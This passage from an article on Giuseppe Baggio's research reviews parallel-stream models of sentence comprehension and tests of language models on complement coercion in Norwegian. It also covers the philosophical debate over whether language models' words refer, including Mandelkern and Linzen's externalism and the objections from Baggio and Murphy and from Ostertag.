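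Kröger and Bekolay (2025), in *A neurobiologically inspired model of sentence comprehension*, arrived at a similar design by trial and error. Their network has a mental lexicon and modules for syntax and semantics. While building it, they found that they needed two parallel pathways. One sends information about word content straight to the semantic module, and the other works out the syntactic structure from word order. The semantic module combines the two to determine who did what to whom. This is some independent support for Baggio, because they added the second pathway to solve an engineering problem. The support is limited, since other engineers might have solved it differently.

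In *Neural generative models and the parallel architecture of language* (2024), Rambelli and colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, tasks from influential linguistic and behavioural experiments. They tested whether its abilities supported parallel theories, in particular the assumption of "autonomous semantics", that meaning can drive composition independently of syntactic structure as well as together with it. GPT-3 solved semantic tasks independently of how the syntax expressed the content, much as people do, although the overall results were mixed. GPT-3's design has no separate streams for meaning and grammar, so if it can still treat meaning as partly independent of syntax, the same behaviour in people does not show that their brains have two streams. Researchers need evidence about the processing itself, which is why the interpretation of brain responses such as the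 N400 and P600 is so important.

Baggio returned to autonomous semantics in a two-page commentary, *Autonomous semantics and syntax on-demand in neurocomputational models of language* (2025). The phrase "on-demand" suggests that semantic processing always runs, while syntax contributes when the reader needs it. For example, a reader who catches only the words "boys", "meal" and "devoured" can guess what happened. A guess based on "dog", "postman" and "chased" is much less reliable, so the reader has to use the word order.

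This seems somewhat at odds with the agreement study by Afoian, Vulchanova and Baggio from the same year, which they present as evidence that processing runs in sequence from the lexicon to grammar to composition. Such a sequence looks like the opposite of two parallel streams. The two claims are compatible if the sequence holds only within the syntax-driven stream, where composition has to wait for grammar by definition. But if the theory allows both early and late effects of grammar, it needs to specify in advance which sentences should produce which.

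### Can language models recover the missing event?

In complement coercion, as in "The journalist began the article", the reader has to supply an unstated activity, such as writing. This makes it a natural test for a theory in which world knowledge plays a role in combining meanings. In 2025, fifteen years after his ERP experiment on such sentences, Baggio and three colleagues asked whether language models could supply the missing activity.

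Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion*, ran the first such tests in Norwegian. They chose it partly because it is a low-resource language, with relatively little text for training models. Its verbs for beginning, continuing and finishing also vary widely in the constructions they take. "Begynne" (begin), for example, normally takes the preposition "på", so a Norwegian begins "on" a book. A model that had only memorised common strings of words would handle this variety less well than one that had learned how the construction works.

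The models had trouble retrieving plausible events and ranking them above less plausible ones. Radaelli and colleagues also conclude that the models did not use the compositional properties of the sentences in their predictions, which would require combining the subject, verb and object. For example, a journalist who begins an article usually begins writing it, while a reader usually begins reading it. A model that responds mainly to the word "article" will predict the same activity for both.

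A companion study, *Context effects on the interpretation of complement coercion* (2025), compared how context affects Norwegian language models' interpretation of coercion sentences. Readers usually meet such sentences within a longer text, where an earlier mention of a deadline makes "writing" more likely and a waiting room makes "reading" more likely. According to *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings* (2026), the Norwegian research covered 17 models and relied on word prediction. In this type of test, the researcher leaves a gap for the missing verb, as in "The journalist began ___ the article", and checks which words the model gives a high probability.

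Models had done poorly on this task in English too. In a 2020 comparison with human judgments, pre-trained language models did not substantially outperform simpler programs that used statistics about which words occur together. In a 2022 test of BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in blanks, the model's three most probable words often did not include the intended event. A shortage of Norwegian text is therefore unlikely to fully explain the Norwegian failures.

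There may not always be a right answer for a model to find. In a 2022 study of naturally occurring English sentences, Gietz and Beekhuizen found that people often disagreed about which event was missing. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) reports that annotators could not even agree on whether a sentence implied an unstated event. The researchers then switched to an easier format, in which people judged how one sentence related to another that spelled out the event, but agreement remained far below the 0.61 to 0.7 that earlier projects had reached with similar judgments.

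These disagreements weaken any test that counts a single verb as correct. They do less damage to the ranking result of Radaelli and colleagues, because people who disagree about whether the journalist was writing or editing the article can still agree that she was not eating it. Even so, a model's score on such a ranking depends on how much the events differ in plausibility.

Word prediction may also underestimate what a model represents. Other researchers have identified words' semantic types with high accuracy by training classifiers on a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in context. A model could therefore represent "article" differently after "began" and still give a low probability to "writing". Similarly, people say "began the article" precisely because they can leave the verb out.

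All these models are weaker than the best of late 2026, and the Norwegian results do not establish a limit on what language models can do. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) has since examined a related type of coercion, in which a word for a container stands for its contents, as when someone drinks a whole bottle. Its subtitle gives the result as "Models Coerce, but do not Preempt". Preemption occurs when an established expression blocks a new one, as "explain this to me" blocks "explain me this". The finding suggests that models can shift a word's meaning to suit its context. But this task is easier than the Norwegian one, because a bottle's contents are more predictable than what someone might do with an article. The strongest current models have yet to be tested on recovering the missing event in Norwegian.

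### Theory before the test

Baggio has also written about how researchers should arrive at theories. In *Theory before the test* (2021), he and Iris van Rooij, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, argue that psychologists concentrate too much on effects, such as a difference in reading times or in the size of an N400. They think psychology should mainly explain capacities, such as the ability to understand a sentence, and that effects are useful to the extent that they help to explain capacities.

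They recommend starting from the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. At the computational level, a theorist specifies which inputs the mind turns into which outputs. The algorithmic level concerns the steps involved, and the implementational level concerns how neurons carry them out. Van Rooij and Baggio argue that a theorist can improve a computational-level theory before collecting any data, in what they call the theoretical cycle. One check is whether a mind with limited time could compute the proposed function. Suppose a theory required readers to compare every combination of word senses in a sentence. Twenty words with three senses each would give about 3.5 billion combinations, so a theorist could reject the theory without running an experiment.

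The coffee experiment followed this advice more than a decade before Baggio co-wrote it, because the formal theory and its predictions came before the recordings. The 2021 argument about competence also begins by specifying a capacity, namely what a speaker can compute and from which inputs.

The 2019 program is further from the ideal. Michalon and Baggio started from a well-known ERP effect and built a system to reproduce the conflict they thought caused it. Van Rooij and Baggio do allow researchers to use effects this way, as clues to a capacity. But the program assigns grammatical roles without interpreting the sentence, so it covers only a small part of what the asyntactic stream is supposed to do. The asyntactic stream also lacks a constraint comparable to compositionality, which limits the meanings the syntax-driven stream can produce. Until Baggio specifies one, it will be hard to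 say which experimental results would count against the asyntactic stream.

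## Baggio's argument about whether language models refer and understand

### From human meaning to machine words

In his philosophical work, Baggio asks whether the words a language model produces pick out anything in the world, a relation philosophers call reference. For example, "Peano" refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, so a sentence containing that name can be right or wrong about him.

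Before he wrote about machines, Baggio had argued in *Meaning in the Brain* that the brain constructs meaning. He also co-wrote a 2023 article, "Are natural kind terms ambiguous?", with the philosopher Jussi Haukioja and two others. Natural kind terms are words for kinds found in nature, such as "water" and "electron", and they are central to the debate about machines. On 31 May 2024, Baggio and Elliot Murphy, who works in a neurosurgery department in Houston, released a preprint replying to an article that *Computational Linguistics* had accepted that April.

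### How a model's "Peano" could refer to Peano

The article, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), was by Matthew Mandelkern, a philosopher, and Tal Linzen, a linguist, both at New York University. In it, they respond to a common argument that a model's words cannot refer. A model trained on text receives only strings of symbols. It has never seen or tasted an apple, and the arrangement of symbols in a text does not settle what they stand for. According to the argument, "apples" in the model's output therefore cannot refer to apples.

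Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have a history. They imagine a picnic where ants happen to form a pattern in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The sentence is false, since the proof was Kurt Gödel's. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have not said anything.

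Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. His only substantial belief about Peano then describes Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's message would be about Gödel, and it would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This is a form of externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history of use in a community and its links to the world.

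They take the idea from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people on each planet had been using it for. Putnam also pointed out that someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still refer to beeches, by deferring to experts.

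Suppose a model is trained on the sentence Luke read and outputs its own version of it. The model's "Peano" comes from the same text as Luke's. For Mandelkern and Linzen, the crucial question is whether the model belongs to the speech community in a way that preserves the link to Peano. They take the fact that it converses fairly normally as some evidence that it does, but they do not claim a decisive argument.

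One possible obstacle is that a speaker may have to intend to use a name as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention cannot be very demanding, since small children refer to things without being able to think clearly about reference or speech communities. They leave open whether a model can have even such an undemanding intention. They distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and make a claim only about the words. The argument also doesn't require the model to understand much, since Luke knows almost nothing about Peano and still refers to him.

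Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano. The example is good evidence that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. But because Izzy has a human brain, the example is weaker evidence about a machine that may lack human concepts and intentions.

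### Which words the argument covers

*On the referential capacity of language models* (Baggio and Murphy, 2024) begins with a reason for wanting Mandelkern and Linzen to be right. If a model's biography of Peano contains the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", readers will want to call the sentence false, because he taught in Turin. But if "Peano" in the model's output refers to nobody, it is hard to see how they can. The sentence would be false only on a reader's interpretation, and another reader might interpret it differently.

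Baggio and Murphy therefore worry that some earlier sceptical arguments, such as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 argument that a model cannot learn meaning from text alone, could leave human readers with too much of the burden of deciding what is true. They consider this urgent partly because researchers use AI to summarise scientific literature and generate hypotheses, and need to know how far to trust the results.

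But Baggio and Murphy think the externalist argument covers only a narrow class of expressions, mainly proper names and natural kind terms. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" have histories of use too, but Baggio and Murphy argue that those histories lead back to concepts, not to things in the world. What other words refer to depends on the speaker's situation. "Here" often refers to the place where the speaker is, and a language model has no obvious location. To interpret "us" and "them", a listener often needs to know whom the speaker has in mind, and Baggio and Murphy hold that a model cannot have anyone in mind.

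Mandelkern and Linzen suggested that models may learn to represent writers' intentions in order to predict their words. Baggio and Murphy answer that representing an intention is different from having one. They also argue that the problem of "here" remains if a model plays a character who appears to have intentions, because the character does not occupy the right kind of space either.

The restriction is reasonable, and an externalist can accept it without giving up the claim about "Peano". Some of the excluded words may also be easier cases than Baggio and Murphy suggest. When a chatbot writes "Here is the summary", "here" refers to the text that follows, and the reader can find that text without knowing where the computer is.

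### The internalist objection

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that externalism gives the wrong account of reference even in people. On their internalist view, words and phrases are algorithms that instruct the brain's systems for thought, planning and reasoning. Each speaker has their own mental language, and people can communicate because these languages overlap enough, not because they share words with causal links to the world.

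Baggio and Murphy give the example of a sentence about a previous emperor of Kansas who is about to announce a new mixtape. Readers understand it although Kansas never had an emperor, which suggests that they relate it to their own model of the world. In another example, John and James are hunting each other. A speaker could say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but not athletically. If both sentences describe the same event, that event was both skilful and unskilful. They take this to show that the descriptions reflect how people think about the event more than what the event is like.

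Neither example is a serious problem for the claim about "Peano". The emperor does not exist, but an externalist can still say that "Kansas" refers to Kansas. The hunting example is not contradictory if there were two chases, each with its own manner.

They have a better argument, based on Haukioja and the philosopher Daniel Cohnitz's distinction between what a word refers to and what makes a particular theory of reference true of that word. Even if a word's history determines what it refers to, the speaker's mental states may be what makes that so. "Peano" might refer through its history only because speakers have the kind of minds that use names that way. If a language model has no relevant mental states, no theory of reference is true of its words. Mandelkern and Linzen could then be right about Luke but wrong about the model.

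This argument depends on the premise that models lack the necessary mental states, which Baggio and Murphy assert without an experiment. They write that language models "patently lack the capacity to form communicative intent", but they do not say what evidence would show that a system had it. Baggio's own brain recordings do not establish the premise, because they support the claim that human readers build and revise discourse models, but not that a speaker needs the same mechanisms to refer. The 2025 coercion tests do not help much either, because a model that fails to supply "writing" has failed at an inference, which is little evidence about whether it has intentions.

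Two of their other objections are less convincing. They point out that models process tokens, which are fragments of text that need not match words or meaningful parts of words. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". They doubt that such fragments can have the kind of history that externalists say reference requires. But Luke's phone also converts his message into digital code, and nobody thinks this breaks the link between his "Peano" and the mathematician.

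Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow even if this model were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. But an externalist would expect the two models to differ, because the sentences in Wikipedia come from a history of people using "Peano" to refer to Peano, which the ant trails lack. The example is therefore more consistent with Mandelkern and Linzen's theory than with an objection to it.

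### From reference to aboutness

Baggio and Murphy first call the externalist claim valid once it is restricted to the right words, but they conclude that neither language models nor their words can refer. These statements are compatible if "valid" means only that the conclusion follows from externalist premises, which they later reject. But their argument about the false biography still applies, so they need another way to explain how a model's output can be false.

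They also suspect that even people cannot, in general, achieve the "word-to-world" contact that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they say that people, rather than words, refer. The difference between people and models must therefore be that people have intentions and mental structures that mediate between language and the world, and that models have neither. This makes the untested premise even more important.

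Baggio and Murphy propose aboutness in place of reference. They argue that a text can have a subject matter without its producer referring to anything. For example, an AI's summary of scientific papers about electrons is about electrons because it has the subject matter that the same claims would have if a person had made them. They add that models can sort texts by topic, and that internal states much less contentious than reference can explain this ability.

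A sentence can be about something without being true or false, as "How heavy is an electron?" is about electrons. To say that a summary is wrong, Baggio and Murphy also need it to make a claim. They could add that it makes the claim a person would have made with the same words. But then the ants' pattern would also qualify, because a person who wrote those words would have made a claim about Peano. Baggio and Murphy might exclude the ants by requiring internal states that track the topic, but their definition does not include this requirement.

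The internalist objection is also in tension with their earlier objection to arguments that make the truth of machine text depend on its readers. In it, they write that a model's output "could only be truth-evaluable in relation to our own language capacity's judgments". Unless aboutness provides a standard that does not depend on the reader, they have returned to the position they wanted to avoid.

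The best externalist answer uses Mandelkern and Linzen's distinction between speakers and words. An externalist can grant that people refer through their mental structures and that a language model doesn't refer to anything. The word "electron" still has an established referent in English, and a model trained on English text reproduces that word. "Peano taught in Bologna" is therefore false whether a person or a machine produced it. The word's history also excludes the ants, which is difficult to do by appealing to aboutness.

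Baggio and Murphy come close to accepting this when they say that the term "electron" is a "rigid designator" in human language, Kripke's name for an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation. If the word designates electrons in human language, they need to explain why it stops doing so when a machine prints it. They could answer that a string produced without a mind only resembles an English word, but that again requires an argument that minds are necessary. Without one, the two sides may differ little about names and kind terms.

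More recent papers take clearer positions on either side of Baggio and Murphy. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models' outputs have no meaning because models lack the communicative intentions and other attitudes that help determine what words mean on a given occasion. Baggio and Murphy agree that models lack communicative intentions but still think the outputs have a subject matter.

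Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that chatbots' outputs are meaningful even if chatbots have no mental states. They consider meaning "a low bar" and point out that people's words can also differ from what they have in mind. For example, a lecturer who says "Gödel" when she means Peano has used a word that refers to Gödel. Such slips are good evidence that a word can refer to something the speaker did not intend on that occasion, but weaker evidence that a word can refer when its producer never intends anything, because the lecturer usually does mean what she says.

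### Ostertag's objection to word histories

Baggio and Murphy reject externalism, whereas the philosopher Gary Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that Mandelkern and Linzen leave out a requirement of Kripke's version of it. Kripke wrote that a person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. A word's history alone therefore does not guarantee that its reference is preserved, because that also depends on speakers' intentions.

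Ostertag's main argument is about explanation. He holds that a "why" question usually contains a hidden contrast. Paresis, for example, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis can explain why John has paresis and two friends without syphilis do not, even though it did not make the disease certain. A good explanation identifies something present in one case and missing in the other.

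A history of use explains why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, because people on Earth have used the word around H2O and never around XYZ. But the history does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water contains oxygen, so any chain that leads from the word back to H2O also leads back to oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether experts could settle the matter, if chemists use "water" only around pure samples of H2O and other people defer to them. But chemists also ask for glasses of ordinary drinking water. If only their scientific usage counts, an externalist has to explain, without appealing to anyone's beliefs or abilities, how other people defer to just those uses. Even scientific usage varies, since a chemist who needs a warm water bath accepts a mixture that would be unsuitable for a study sensitive to isotopes.

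This is a strong objection to what Ostertag calls naive externalism, the view that history alone fixes reference. Ostertag acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not quite hold that view, and they leave the question of intentions open. The oxygen problem also applies to people. Since "water" does refer to H2O in English, something must have fixed its reference, and a model's word might inherit that reference. Kripke's requirement is therefore the more serious difficulty for machines, because it concerns how a word's reference passes from one user to the next.

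Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have referential intentions, or if deferring to other people's usage is not essential to reference. He doubts that either condition holds. His argument gives some support to Baggio and Murphy's view that intentions are important, but none to their more general claim that externalism fails.

### Sleep-talking and Baggio's public comments on AI

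Baggio has a forthcoming article called "Machine language as somniloquy: How the neuroscience of sleep illuminates generative AI". Somniloquy is the technical term for sleep-talking.

Sleep-talking is a useful comparison because it can be well formed. *What Does the Sleeping Brain Say?*, a study of healthy sleepers and people with sleep disorders, found that 59 per cent of the utterances were nonverbal, such as mumbles, shouts and laughs. The rest included 3,349 understandable words, of which "no" was the most frequent. Nearly 13 per cent of speech episodes contained subordinate clauses, and sleepers left the usual gaps for another person to reply. The researchers concluded that sleep-talking resembles waking speech in its syntax, semantics and turn-taking. Fluent speech with pauses for replies therefore doesn't show that the speaker is awake and trying to communicate with someone in the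 room.

The comparison is less helpful on reference, because a sleeper still has a human brain with a lifetime of memories and concepts. Baggio and Murphy say machines lack both intentions and suitable mental structures, whereas a sleeper may lack only the intentions. If someone mumbles "Peano" in her sleep and the word refers to Peano, a speaker can refer without having a communicative intention at that moment. An internalist could then base the contrast with machines on mental structures alone. If the mumbled word does not refer, intentions matter more, and a sleeper is more like a machine. A dreamer may also intend to address someone in the dream, so sleep-talking is not clearly speech without intentions.

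Baggio has also written about AI for wider audiences. He and Radaelli, lead author on the Norwegian coercion tests, wrote the chapter "Language and intelligence in minds and machines" for *Humanities Perspectives on AI*, an interdisciplinary introduction published in 2026. His 2025 commentary in *Nature* appeared in print as "AI could help to integrate theories of cognition".

Baggio lists a more sceptically titled contribution to the debate in universities, "What if generative AI is not here to stay?", published in 2025 in *Universitetsavisa*, NTNU's university newspaper. The title challenges the common assumption that universities must adapt to a permanent technology, though it is a question rather than a forecast.
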